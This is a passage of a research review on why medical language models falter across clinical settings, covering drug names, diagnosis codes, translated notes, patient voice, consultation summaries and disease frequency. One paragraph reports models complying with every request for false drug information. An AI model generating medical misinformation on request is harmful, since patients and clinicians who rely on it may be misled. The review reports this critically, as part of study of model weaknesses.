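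A dictionary of abbreviations narrows the possible expansions, but a system must still choose among them. *End-to-end pipeline for automated heart failure diagnosis with clinical notes using SNOMED-CT* uses an English dictionary with 5,794 expansions for 3,758 abbreviations. Knowing which hospital department a note comes from can help with the choice. The system in *Development and Validation of Human-AI Collaborative Workflow in SNOMED CT Mapping* expands "PCI" to "percutaneous coronary intervention" if the note comes from cardiology, and possibly to something else if it does not. This would help less in general practice, where the same doctor treats heart, skin and joint problems. A review by Kugic et al. (2024) found that few studies of clinical notes cover single-letter abbreviations, which general practitioners use heavily in layouts such as SOEP.

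### Brand and generic drug names

Americans call paracetamol acetaminophen. They may also know it as Tylenol, and people in Britain and Australia may know it as Panadol, so a model has to connect all four names to the same facts about the drug.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, tested this by swapping the drug names in exam questions. From RxNorm, a US catalogue, they selected 525 generic names and paired each with one brand name. A program then replaced the generic names with brand names in MedQA and MedMCQA. Two physicians removed questions that the swap had made wrong or ambiguous, such as those where the brand name of a cream replaced a drug given intravenously. This left 726 questions, each with the same right answer before and after the swap.

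| Model (all from 2024) | Original questions | With brand names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 87.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.1% | 81.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 76.6% | 69.7% |
| Phi-3-medium | 65.4% | 56.9% |

The average drop was about four percentage points. GPT-4o's drop was 21 questions. Some of the other results look odd. Gemini 1 Pro improved by four points, and GPT-3.5 scored 97% on the original questions, well above the score of GPT-4o, a stronger model.

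When Gallifant and colleagues asked directly which brand name matched which generic, the larger models were right more than 97% of the time, so the models' failures were not due to never having learned the names. But the median generic name occurred about 137,000 times in the Dolma text corpus, and the median brand name only 698 times. Most of what a model has learned about a drug's uses and side effects is therefore probably tied to the generic name, and a question about the brand requires the extra step of matching it to the generic.

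Scores fell more on MedMCQA than on MedQA. Gallifant and colleagues attribute this to leaked test questions, since 99% of MedQA's test set overlapped with text in Dolma, compared with 34% of MedMCQA's. A model that has memorised a question may still answer it correctly after one word changes. If so, MedMCQA is the better guide to how a model will perform in a clinic, whose notes were not in its training data. On that benchmark GPT-4o lost four points and Llama-3-70B lost more than eleven.

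Two medically fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B lost 14 and 15 points after the swap, while the original model lost 7. The fine-tuned versions still scored higher than the original after the swap, so fine-tuning helped, but less than the unmodified exams suggested.

Later work has found the same gap between matching a drug's names and applying that information. *When helpfulness backfires* describes 50 requests for false medical information that made sense only if a drug's brand and generic versions were different drugs. Three GPT-4-generation models complied with all 50, although they could match the names almost perfectly. Llama3-70B refused most often, rejecting 21 of the 50. The models' readiness to comply contributed as much to these failures as terminology did.

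Models also use different drug names depending on who is asking. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), which covers mental health advice, answers that mentioned sertraline used the brand name Zoloft 16.5% of the time for clinicians and 35.3% of the time for people asking about their own treatment. The name Zoloft may help an American patient, but in Britain the brand is Lustral.

Generic names often have an ending that shows the drug's class, such as "-cillin" for penicillins. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) invented drugs such as "dimicillin" to study how models use these endings. Models accepted these as real more often than names without a pharmaceutical ending. They also altered the names of 653 real drugs, replacing the first part, the ending or both. When Qwen2.5-7B had to pick a drug's definition, it relied mainly on the ending for 206 of the 653. OLMo-3-7B relied on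 endings somewhat more for drugs that were rare in its training data. It also described antazoline, an antihistamine, as working like naphazoline, a decongestant.

Mo and colleagues traced the effect inside two models by running a prompt containing a drug name with a real ending, then copying some of the resulting activations into a run where the ending was meaningless. Copying from the last token of the drug's name had a strong effect in the early and middle layers, and copying from the end of the prompt had a strong effect in later layers. The models thus seem to identify the drug's class at the name and then use it to choose an answer. The way a name was split into tokens was not significantly associated with reliance on its ending, so unusual splits don't explain the mistakes.

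Brand names usually lack these endings, so a model cannot use the ending of "Lustral" to work out what the drug is. Other names are misleading, and *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) reports that models rely too much on names to identify the ingredients of Chinese medicines.

Misspelling adds to the difficulty. *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models* compares two small specialised models on brand and generic names. On terms from RxNorm, the American drug catalogue, brand names were about as easy as generic ones or slightly harder. On an external set of terms outside the models' vocabulary, the odds of a correct answer for a brand name were 53% of the odds for a generic name with one model and 35% with the other. A developer who tested only on RxNorm would have missed most of this difference.

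### Diagnosis codes

Clinics record diagnoses in several coding systems, and the same characters can mean different things in each. High blood pressure is an example:

| System | Typical use | Code | Meaning of the same characters in ICD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-10 | Hospitals | I10 | High blood pressure |
| ICPC | General practice, including Dutch practices | K86 | Other diseases of the pancreas |
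| Read version 2 | Older British general practice records | G20 | Parkinson's disease |
| SNOMED CT | Many newer record systems | 59621000 | None |

A model that has mostly seen ICD-10 codes could read K86 in a Dutch patient's record as pancreatic disease when it means hypertension. This is concept shift, since the code's meaning depends on where the record comes from. It is easy to fix if the developer knows which coding system the practice uses, because a lookup table can replace each code with its description before the text reaches the model. SNOMED CT codes need to be looked up in the right national edition, as countries add their own concepts and drugs to the international version.

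Assigning codes is harder than reading them, because the model has to reproduce an exact identifier. *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* reports that before fine-tuning, two small models rarely produced the exact code for diagnoses with medical abbreviations. GPT-4o mini did so 3.55% of the time, and Llama-3.2-1B almost never did. After a first round of fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-1B reached 94% on abbreviations and 58% on misspelled diagnoses. It got none of the full clinical notes right, so learning the codes and their abbreviations was clearly not enough to find the diagnoses in a real note. A second, enhanced round raised its scores to 97% on abbreviations, 94% on misspellings and 69% on full notes.

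Codes are also a poor substitute for the text. *Large Language Model Symptom Identification From Clinical Text*, a study of US emergency department notes, found that ICD-10 codes identified patients' symptoms with an F1 of 0.45, lower than that of any language model that read the notes. The problem is probably similar in general practice, where doctors often leave symptoms uncoded.

### Notes in other languages

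A clinic whose notes are not in English can use a model trained on its own language, or translate the notes and use an English model. Muizelaar, Haas and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting patient lifestyle characteristics from Dutch clinical text with BERT models*, compared the two approaches at HagaZiekenhuis, a large Dutch hospital. The models classified each note as describing a current user, previous user or non-user of tobacco, alcohol or drugs, or as giving no information. The researchers labelled 4,700 notes by hand and kept a fifth for testing.

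The Dutch model, MedRoBERTa.nl-HAGA, had been through pretraining on Dutch clinical notes and continued pretraining on about 149,000 documents from this hospital. The English models, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT, had no such local pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned them on the labelled notes, once in Dutch and once in a machine translation. All are older, smaller BERT models. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class:

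| Model and language of the notes | Smoking | Alcohol | Drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedRoBERTa.nl-HAGA, Dutch | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| ClinicalBERT, translated | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| ClinicalBERT, Dutch | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| BioBERT, translated | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| BioBERT, Dutch | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.39 |

Translation made ClinicalBERT competitive with the Dutch model on smoking and alcohol use. The large gap in macro F1 on drug use comes mainly from one patient, the only previous drug user in the test set, whom only the Dutch model classified correctly. Macro F1 weights that patient's class as heavily as the class of non-users, which has hundreds of patients.

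ClinicalBERT's training probably failed in the test on untranslated smoking notes. It scored 0.25, when always answering "no information" would have scored about 0.20, and BioBERT, also an English model, scored 0.87 on the same Dutch text. Smoking status depends on a few easily translated words, and translation may work less well for a vague account of dizziness. Abbreviations are a particular risk because they differ between languages. The heart failure pipeline mentioned above expands them in German notes before translating the notes into English.

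Larger models can skip the translation step. *The potential of Generative Pre-trained Transformer 4 (GPT-4) to analyse medical notes* (Menezes, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on seven notes from each of eight university hospitals in the United States, Colombia, Singapore and Italy. GPT-4 read each note in its original language and answered 14 questions in English. Two physicians at each hospital judged the answers about its notes. Both agreed with GPT-4 on 88% of answers about the Spanish notes, 84% for Italian and 77% for English.

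This doesn't show that GPT-4 reads Spanish better than English. The study included only seven Spanish notes and seven Italian ones, each set came from one hospital, and different physicians judged each hospital's notes. The physicians also saw GPT-4's answers before writing their own, which probably raised agreement. Still, nothing in the study suggests that language was the main difficulty. Of the 80 answers that both physicians rejected, 47 involved a wrong or missing inference, and 23 missed information stated in the note.

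More recent tests also suggest that formal medical text in other widely used languages is a small obstacle. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each correctly answered about 96% of the 400 questions from Japan's 2025 medical exam. Hospital records are harder. *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring* tested 17 systems on calculating a standard score for a patient's other illnesses from German diagnosis lists, and the best accuracy was 78.5%. That task also requires applying the scoring rules, so language may account for only some of the errors.

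In the SNOMED CT mapping study, human coders coded bilingual clinical text more accurately and in about half the time when they had a model's suggestions.

### When terminology is a small obstacle

In some settings the vocabulary carries over almost unchanged. Piotrkowicz, Johnson and Hall (2019), in *Finding relevant free-text radiology reports at scale with IBM Watson Content Analytics*, built dictionaries and rules to search radiology reports from Leeds, England, for hydronephrosis (swelling of the kidney) and cancer that had spread to the brain. They then applied the rules to MIMIC reports from Boston, after allowing for spellings such as "tumor" and adding a few terms common there.

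For hydronephrosis, precision was 94% in Leeds and 93% in Boston, and recall was about 95% in both. For brain metastases, precision fell from 89% to 84% and recall from 94% to 88%. The system was not a language model, and an oncologist checked only 100 reports for each condition. The system had flagged half of those reports, so recall across all reports is probably lower than these figures. Even so, the losses were small considering how minor the changes were.

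Piotrkowicz and colleagues credit the overlap in medical training and terminology across the English-speaking world, especially in technical reports. Radiologists write for doctors in other parts of the hospital, so they have reason to use widely known words. Hydronephrosis also has a few unmistakable names, whereas a report may describe brain metastases only as "multiple lesions". The researchers doubt that their negation rules would work as well in clinical notes, where a doctor may write that a patient "denies" numbness.

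Changing single words often has little effect on language models' accuracy. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites an earlier test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stayed close to their normal accuracy when a word was misspelled or replaced by a synonym. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, Zhao and Yang (2026) replaced medical terms with everyday ones in 300 test items. The scores of four small models fell by an average of 1.4 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Adding a false health claim to the prompt lowered their scores by 7.2 points. But serious individual errors can occur even when the average barely changes. In a question about a lupus patient with a blood clot, renaming the laboratory tests led two of the four models to change a right answer to a wrong one.

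Most of these tests gave the model a full question or a report written for other people. Terminology is likely to be a much larger obstacle in short notes that doctors write as reminders to themselves, with abbreviations that only their practice understands. A glossary in the prompt can supply meanings that the model never learned. But if the practice uses "MS" in two ways, the model also needs other parts of the record, such as the patient's diagnoses and prescriptions, to interpret "MS unchanged".

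## Consultation style: how patients speak and how the story is told

One MedQA exam question describes, in one paragraph, a 53-year-old shopkeeper with eight months of irritability, forgetfulness and trouble finding words. It also includes his blood pressure, reflexes, memory test score and lack of hallucinations. The description uses a doctor's vocabulary and contains everything needed to choose among the four possible diagnoses.

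In a consultation, the same man might say only that his son is worried about him because he has been rude to customers. The doctor has to ask about his memory, find out whether he sees things that aren't there, and examine him. The patient may answer in words that no textbook uses, or may not remember when the trouble started.

A model trained on written cases can fail in a consultation in two ways. It may have all the facts but misinterpret them because of how the patient tells the story. This is covariate shift, since the wording changes while the right diagnosis stays the same. The model may also lack important facts and answer without asking for them, which better interpretation of the text can't fix. Most experiments test only one of these failures.

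### How long consultations last and what form they take

How much patients tell a doctor depends partly on how long the consultation lasts. BMJ's *Primary care consultations last less than 5 minutes* (2017) describes a review of 178 studies covering 67 countries and more than 28.5 million consultations. The average primary care consultation lasted 48 seconds in Bangladesh and 22.5 minutes in Sweden. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the US average was about 20 minutes, while 18 countries that together have half the world's population averaged five minutes or less. Doctors in Pakistan, Bangladesh and China, where there is no appointment system, may hold more than 90 consultations a day. A model that asks ten questions before answering might therefore be usable in Sweden but too slow for Bangladesh.

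Consultations also vary in format. General practices in England recorded 30.0 million appointments in May 2026, of which 60.5% were face to face (NHS Digital, 2026). Patients also sent practices 83 million online consultation requests in 12 months, including 8.6 million in February 2026 (NHS England, 2026). Clinical Services Journal's *Almost every GP now offers online access for patients* cites a national survey in which, for the first time, more respondents had contacted their practice online than by phone. A doctor on the phone can ask about a rash they can't see, but a doctor or model reading a written request has only what the patient thought to type.

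### The same case in three voices

*Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) tested how well models diagnose a case when the patient tells the story. The researchers used a Gemini model to retell 1,000 MedQA cases in three voices. The clinical voice stays close to the original. The other two are in the patient's first person. The socioeconomic voice adds worries about money and work, and the cultural voice adds talk of family, tradition and bodily metaphors. An automated auditor checked that each retelling kept every original fact. Three physicians read 300 of the retellings and found no fact missing or altered.

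Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters then answered the questions. Their mean accuracy was 63.5% in the clinical voice, 54.6% in the socioeconomic voice and 53.1% in the cultural voice. On average, the two patient voices led to 26% more wrong answers than the clinical voice. Every model did worse in both patient voices. Larger models were more accurate overall, but the gap between the voices did not detectably shrink with size.

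Two medically fine-tuned models also lost accuracy in the cultural voice. MedGemma 4B fell from 66.7% in the clinical voice to 51.4% in the cultural voice, the second-largest drop of the twelve models. OpenBioLLM, a medical version of Llama 3 8B, had a smaller drop, from 52.2% to 42.7%, but it was also the least accurate model in the clinical voice. The researchers did not test the general models that these two are based on, so the study can't show whether medical training widened or narrowed the gap.

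One case is the shopkeeper, who has Pick's disease, a form of frontotemporal dementia. One of the wrong options is Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations. In the clinical version, he denies hallucinations, and 8 of 11 models chose Pick's disease. In the cultural version, he says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and 8 of the 11 chose Lewy body dementia, while only 2 chose Pick's. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models mistook the metaphor for a symptom.

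The metaphor may have contributed to the models' mistake, but they made the same one in the socioeconomic version, where the man says "I ain't seeing things" and mentions no phantoms or spirits. Their answers split in exactly the same way, even though that version ended with the whole original vignette, including the statement that he had no hallucinations.

The patient versions also differ from the clinical ones in length and content, not only in voice. The two sets of patient versions averaged 261 and 301 words, while the clinical versions averaged 117. According to one automated judge, 86% of the socioeconomic and 79% of the cultural retellings added a clinically relevant detail, such as a home remedy, compared with 23% of the clinical ones. About half of the patient versions did not give the patient's age as a number. The Gemini model also wrote the patient versions at a higher temperature,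 which makes its word choice more random.

Singh and colleagues checked some of these explanations. The gap was about the same for longer and shorter retellings and did not grow with the number of added details. On 106 questions where both patient versions included the age and added at most one relevant detail, the gap was 6.5 percentage points, compared with 9.6 overall. On 84 socioeconomic retellings that, like the shopkeeper's, contained the entire original vignette, it was 6.8 points, so missing facts can't explain all of it. But the researchers did not produce a clinical version at the higher temperature, so they can't separate the effect of the voice from that of the temperature.

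It is also unclear how many patients talk like this. The shopkeeper in the cultural version says that the names of things "hide from my tongue like shy birds in a thicket", and then gives his pulse, blood pressure and memory score. Because every version supplies the examination results, the study tests only whether models misread a complete story, not whether they would ask for missing information.

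### Prompts and rewriting as remedies

Singh and colleagues also tested ways of closing the gap. These are the averages for 11 of the models, without OpenBioLLM:

| Method | Clinical voice | Patient voices | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
| Reason step by step | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 |
| Instruction to ignore the patient's style | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
| Both prompts | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 |
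| Fill in a fixed form, then answer | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |
| Rewrite as a vignette, then answer | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |

Telling the models to ignore the patient's style narrowed the gap only by making them worse on the clinical voice. The fixed form, with fields such as symptoms and medications, halved the gap but lowered accuracy for everyone because it lost too much information.

Rewriting worked better. The model first turned the patient's account into a third-person vignette, leaving out money worries, emotions and metaphors, and then answered from the vignette alone. This halved the gap and raised accuracy on the patient voices by 3.9 points. With the shopkeeper's cultural version, the number of models choosing Pick's disease rose from two to eight.

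Rewriting narrowed the gap between the clinical and patient voices more than step-by-step reasoning did, but accuracy on the patient voices was 58.6% with both methods. The gap stayed wide under step-by-step reasoning because accuracy on the clinical voice also improved. A clinic that receives only patients' own words would have gained as much from step-by-step reasoning, which is the simpler prompt. The researchers suggest combining the two methods but did not test this.

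Rewriting also introduces errors. In 34% of the rewrites of patient accounts, the model stated an age that the patient had not given, and the median error was eight years. Vital signs, laboratory values or doses that weren't in the account appeared in 29% of the socioeconomic rewrites and 19% of the cultural ones. Models often added stock phrases such as "no known drug allergies", which would be dangerous in the record of a patient whom nobody had asked about allergies. They also omitted facts, keeping 96% of those in the clinical voice but only 84% and 81% of those in the patient voices. Singh and colleagues advise keeping the original account visible to the clinician.

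The method also depends on a model that follows instructions. OpenBioLLM often failed to produce a usable vignette or answer, and its accuracy on the clinical voice fell from 52% to 11%. The researchers suspect that medical fine-tuning damaged its ability to follow instructions.

All twelve models are small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. The study tested no proprietary frontier models, which do far better on MedQA and might lose less accuracy when the patient speaks.

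### Typos, hedging and emotional language

Smaller changes can also affect a model's advice. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, used 147 health questions from a Reddit forum and 61 synthetic cancer cases with patient messages. They added typos or extra spaces, or had Llama-3-8B insert either hedges such as "maybe" and "sort of" or exclamations and emphatic words such as "really". They then checked whether four models, including GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B, gave the same advice about managing at home, seeing a clinician and having tests.

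A model's advice can vary between runs even when the message stays the same, so the researchers subtracted that variation. The remaining changes in advice about managing at home, in percentage points, were these:

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Wrong switch to managing at home |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |

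The overall accuracy of the advice did not change, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the increase in patients wrongly told to stay at home. But typos lowered diagnostic accuracy on 1,333 cases from exams and dermatology, by 7.0 points when the model read a vignette and by 6.5 points when it questioned a simulated patient. These drops are larger than the one Zhao and Yang found with everyday words, although the two studies used different models and questions. The models in Gourabathina and colleagues' study are now several generations old, and Llama-3-8B both made some of the changes and classified the advice.

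A doctor's judgement may depend on style as well. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared a similar set of four models with 36 US medical students on 800 texts. The students recommended home management much more often than the models did, but they agreed with one another only moderately, so their answers aren't a reliable standard of correctness.

The researchers conclude that changes in gender and style affected the models more than the students. They base this on mutual information, which measures how well the decision about the original text predicts the decision about the altered one. This is a poor measure of stability here, because the models rarely recommended managing at home. A model that gave every patient the same advice would score zero, the lowest possible value, even though its advice never changed. The direct counts of changed advice in *The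 Medium is the Message* are better evidence that models are unstable, though they include no comparison with people.

MedPerturb also tested summaries of simulated consultations. Two copies of GPT-4 played doctor and patient in a consultation based on a vignette, and GPT-4 then summarised the patient's answers. Students who read the summary recommended managing at home over 30% more often than those who read the original vignette, and recommended tests or other resources about 20% less often. The models' recommendations barely changed on average. One explanation Gourabathina and colleagues offer is that the generated text left out or obscured clinically relevant information. If so, the students may have responded sensibly to the text they were given.

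Mama, Sheri and colleagues (2025), in *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight*, tested rambling accounts. They had a language model write 3,600 sets of patient descriptions, each with a clean, a moderately noisy and a very noisy version. They fine-tuned three small, older models on clean text only:

| Test text | BERT | ClinicalBERT | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.3% | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Moderately noisy | 86.7% | 83.8% | 92.5% |
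| Very noisy | 79.2% | 86.2% | 87.1% |

ClinicalBERT's earlier training on hospital notes gave it no consistent advantage over BERT. The noise also sometimes changed the medical content. In one very noisy account of psoriasis, the patient mentions hives, pollen and a new cat, which could lead a doctor to consider an allergy. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from misleading facts rather than rambling speech.

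### Summarising general practice consultations

When a model only summarises a consultation, the doctor asks the questions and the model has to pick out the important facts. Haniff, Meng and colleagues, in *Use of artificial intelligence to transcribe and summarise general practice consultations* (2025), tested this in Glasgow on 47 recordings of mock British consultations between an experienced GP and an actor. They began with four models. Three small ones, BART, BioBART and Flan-T5, had been fine-tuned on 1,700 doctor–patient dialogues, but the researchers dropped them early because their summaries were incomplete. GPT-4, with a single example in its prompt, summarised all 47 consultations.

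Two reviewers scored each summary for completeness, and 38 of the 47 (81%) scored about 46 or more out of 52. These scores overstate the quality somewhat, because a section that did not apply to a consultation received full marks. In 18 summaries (38%), the reviewers noted missing negative findings, such as a symptom the patient had denied. The shopkeeper's diagnosis depended on one such finding, his lack of hallucinations. In 14 summaries (30%), GPT-4 left out numbers from the physical examination, such as blood pressure, or described them only as usual. Two summaries omitted an allergy or a past reaction to penicillin.

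Haniff and colleagues used recordings made for training GPs, which are probably tidier than real consultations. GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer ones may omit less. Even so, a practice should check for these errors, since a missing negative is easy to overlook in a fluent summary.

### Asking for missing facts

In *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025) removed one category of information at a time from exam questions and measured how accurately models of the GPT-4o generation answered them. On MedQA, accuracy fell most without the physical examination or the test results, which a patient writing from home usually can't supply. On Medbullets, a harder set of questions, it fell most without the patient's history. The models had to choose an answer, so the experiment can't show whether they would have asked for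 the missing information.

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines*, tested how well models question patients. Each model was given a simulated patient's basic details and main complaint and could ask five questions. GPT-4o-mini then made a diagnosis from the answers, so the score depended on how useful the questions were. The diagnosis was right 68.2% of the time when human clinicians asked the questions and 74.6% when GPT-4.1 did. With MedGemma 4B it was right 65.9% of the time, below the clinicians despite the model's medical training.

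Training on the task itself helped more. After fine-tuning on 3,000 pre-consultation dialogues, Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters matched or beat GPT-4.1. Asking more questions did not reliably help, because models sometimes asked about details that had little to do with the diagnosis. In Korean the Qwen models asked about a wider range of symptoms, while in English they kept following up on one symptom and reached the right diagnosis more often. The simulated patients chose their answers from a list, so the test did not require models to interpret patients' own words.

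A model that asks good questions must also put them in a form that patients will read. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes tests on WhatsApp of triage chatbots, which advise users how urgently they need care. MedGemma tended to send long replies with bullet points, and a 600-character limit did not fully fix this. ChatGPT adapted more easily to short messages.

Triage is also where a wrong guess can do the most harm. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overestimated it in 64.8% of cases suitable for home care. However, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that such failure rates partly reflect how the test is set up.

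Research on how models question patients has included recent frontier models, unlike the experiments on style. In *KlinikeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 31 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 333 cases written by clinicians from Canada and China. A model had up to 32 turns to question a simulated patient, order tests and record a diagnosis. To pass, it had to make the right diagnosis, carry out every required action and ask about every topic on the clinicians' list.

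Claude Opus 5 made the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases but passed only 29.4%. Unasked questions were only part of the reason. It covered 89.9% of the required topics on average, but completed all the required actions, such as ordering a test, in only 44.1% of cases. A topic also didn't count if the patient brought it up before the model asked. GPT-6 Astra similarly covered 88.0% of topics and passed 24.3% of cases. Both models were much better at history-taking than those in GPBench, although their scores aren't directly comparable with GPBench scores.

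Some models did far worse in conversation than with a written summary of the case. DeepSeek-v4-pro's diagnostic accuracy fell from 63.9% to 29.4%, although it covered 87.8% of the required topics, almost as many as GPT-6 Astra. It completed the required actions in 13.8% of cases, so it seems to have had more trouble managing the rest of the consultation than taking a history. GPT-5.4, by contrast, was 12.9 points more accurate in conversation.

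KlinikeBench consists mostly of internal medicine cases, chosen by disease rather than by what general practitioners commonly see. Fang and colleagues also did not present the same patient in different voices, so their results can't show whether frontier models have the weakness that Singh and colleagues found in small ones.

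## Patient population: disease frequency, case mix and resources

A model can interpret a patient's words correctly and still misjudge the case if the illness is more or less common locally than in its training data. Fever with chills and a headache is usually a viral infection in a Norwegian general practice, but it may well be malaria in a Nigerian clinic, which may have no laboratory to confirm the diagnosis.

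### Correcting for disease frequency

If only the frequency of the disease differs, a developer can correct the model's probabilities with Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) × p(y) / p(x)

The rule holds for the general data and for the clinic. Under label shift p(x|y) is the same in both, so it cancels when one equation is divided by the other:

p_local(y|x) / p_general(y|x) = [p_local(y) / p_general(y)] × [p_general(x) / p_local(x)]

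The last factor is the same for every diagnosis. The developer can therefore leave it out and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

p_local(y|x) ∝ p_general(y|x) × p_local(y) / p_general(y)

Take a set of fever findings that is five times as common in malaria as in other fevers, which is called a likelihood ratio of 5. Where malaria causes 2% of fevers, the odds of malaria rise from 2:98 to 10:98, a probability of 9%. Where it causes 40%, they rise from 40:60 to 200:60, or 77%. A developer whose model gives the first figure can calculate the second without looking at the findings again:

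| Diagnosis | Model's probability | Local frequency ÷ general frequency | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 0.093 | 0.40 / 0.02 = 20 | 1.85 | 77% |
| Other fever | 0.907 | 0.60 / 0.98 = 0.61 | 0.56 | 23% |

The developer needs to know how common malaria is both at the clinic and in the training data. The clinic's test results can supply the local frequency, though it may change with the season. For a classifier, the frequency in the training data is the share of malaria cases among the training labels. A chatbot has no such labels, so nobody knows what total to divide the malaria cases by.

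### When the correction fails

The correction is valid only if malaria presents the same way everywhere, but disease in primary care is often earlier and milder than in hospital. The same finding or test can therefore perform differently in the two settings, which is known as the spectrum effect.

Suppose the findings above had a likelihood ratio of 5 because they occurred in 50% of hospital patients with malaria and 10% of those with other fevers. At the clinic, where people come on the first day of illness, only 25% of malaria patients have them. The likelihood ratio is then 2.5, and the probability of malaria in a patient with the findings is 63% rather than the 77% calculated from the hospital figures. For a patient without the findings, the hospital figures give 27%, but the correct probability is 36%. This second error is more dangerous because someone with early malaria could be sent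 home untreated. The other fevers may also be milder at the clinic and produce the findings less often, which would push the likelihood ratio back up. Confirmed local cases are needed to determine which effect is larger.

Those cases need accurate labels. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) warns that when a disease is rare, labelling errors mainly distort the measured sensitivity. Suppose a language model labels 1,000 notes. It correctly labels the 20 from patients with malaria, but wrongly labels 5% of the other 980 as malaria, which adds 49 false cases to the 20 real ones. A perfect diagnostic model would reject all 49, so its measured sensitivity would be 29%. If 400 of the notes were from patients with malaria, the same error rate would give 93%. A developer could easily mistake that difference for a spectrum effect.

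The right action depends on the available resources as well as the probability of disease. A health worker with rapid malaria tests should use one, while a colleague without them may have to treat on suspicion or send the patient elsewhere. This difference in the right action for similar patients is a form of concept shift.

A model may also give advice suited to the wrong health system. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash inferred the patient's location from the language of the message and changed its emergency advice accordingly. A person in an American city writing in a language other than English could therefore get advice meant for a different country. When the prompt stated that the patient was in the United States, the model applied American norms. The study covered one model and one set of neurological symptoms, but adding the country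 to the prompt takes little effort.

### Where language models get their frequencies

People write about diseases for many reasons besides how common they are, so researchers have asked whether models learn how often diseases appear in text instead of how often they occur in populations.

In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for racial, ethnic and gender groups in The Pile, a large English training corpus. They also ranked the groups for each disease by the probability that various models assigned to sentences stating that patients with the disease are usually from that group. For 15 of the diseases, they could compare these rankings with US survey data using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

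For models trained only on The Pile, tau against the real rankings was close to zero at every size. The models' rankings usually matched the counts in The Pile better, especially for gender, but often put a different racial group first. None of the other open models of the time, including Llama 3, scored above 0.33 against the real rankings. Continued pretraining on medical text did not fix the mismatch.

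The comparison was a little biased against the models because the survey data gave rates, such as cases per 10,000 Indigenous people, while the sentences were about who most patients are. White Americans can be the majority of patients with a disease that is more common among Indigenous Americans, so an accurate model could still have scored badly.

Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Seeds of Stereotypes*, compared shares of patients by searching for 18 diseases in RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens. Terms for Black people made up 46% of the racial terms near these diseases, although Black people are about 12% of the US population. Part of the excess may come from "black" used as a colour, and from writers who mention race only when a patient isn't white. GPT-4 exaggerated the share of Black patients even more than the text did, for example with high blood pressure.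 But it also overstated the share of Hispanic patients with tuberculosis, whom the text under-represented. Hansen and colleagues call their evidence mixed on whether frequency in the text is the main cause of the model's errors.

A more direct test concerns diagnosis itself. Jia, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, built a diagnostic program that knows nothing except how often words occur together. For each diagnosis d and findings x₁, x₂ and so on, it calculates

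score(d) = [C(d) / N] × [C(d,x₁) / C(d)] × [C(d,x₂) / C(d)] × …

Here C(d) is the number of times the diagnosis appears in the corpus, C(d,x) is the number of times it appears near a finding, and N is the size of the corpus. The first factor serves as p(y) and comes entirely from text. Using Dolma, the program correctly answered 46.7% of 719 five-option MedQA diagnosis questions. OLMo 7B, an older model pretrained on Dolma, correctly answered 44.1%.

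Word counts are enough to reach OLMo's score, but they don't explain which questions it gets right. OLMo and the word-count method were both right on 24.8% of the questions, barely more than the 20.6% expected if their successes were unrelated.

Evidence on rare diseases is similarly unclear. *MoBayes* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, working alone, was much less accurate on the rarest third of 49 diseases, and attributes this to their scarcity in medical text. But in *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), limiting the comparison to diseases that appear equally often in a corpus only reduced the gap between ultra-rare diseases and somewhat more common ones from 15.9 to 15.1 percentage points. Something other than the number of mentions must account for most of that gap, though the study doesn't establish what.

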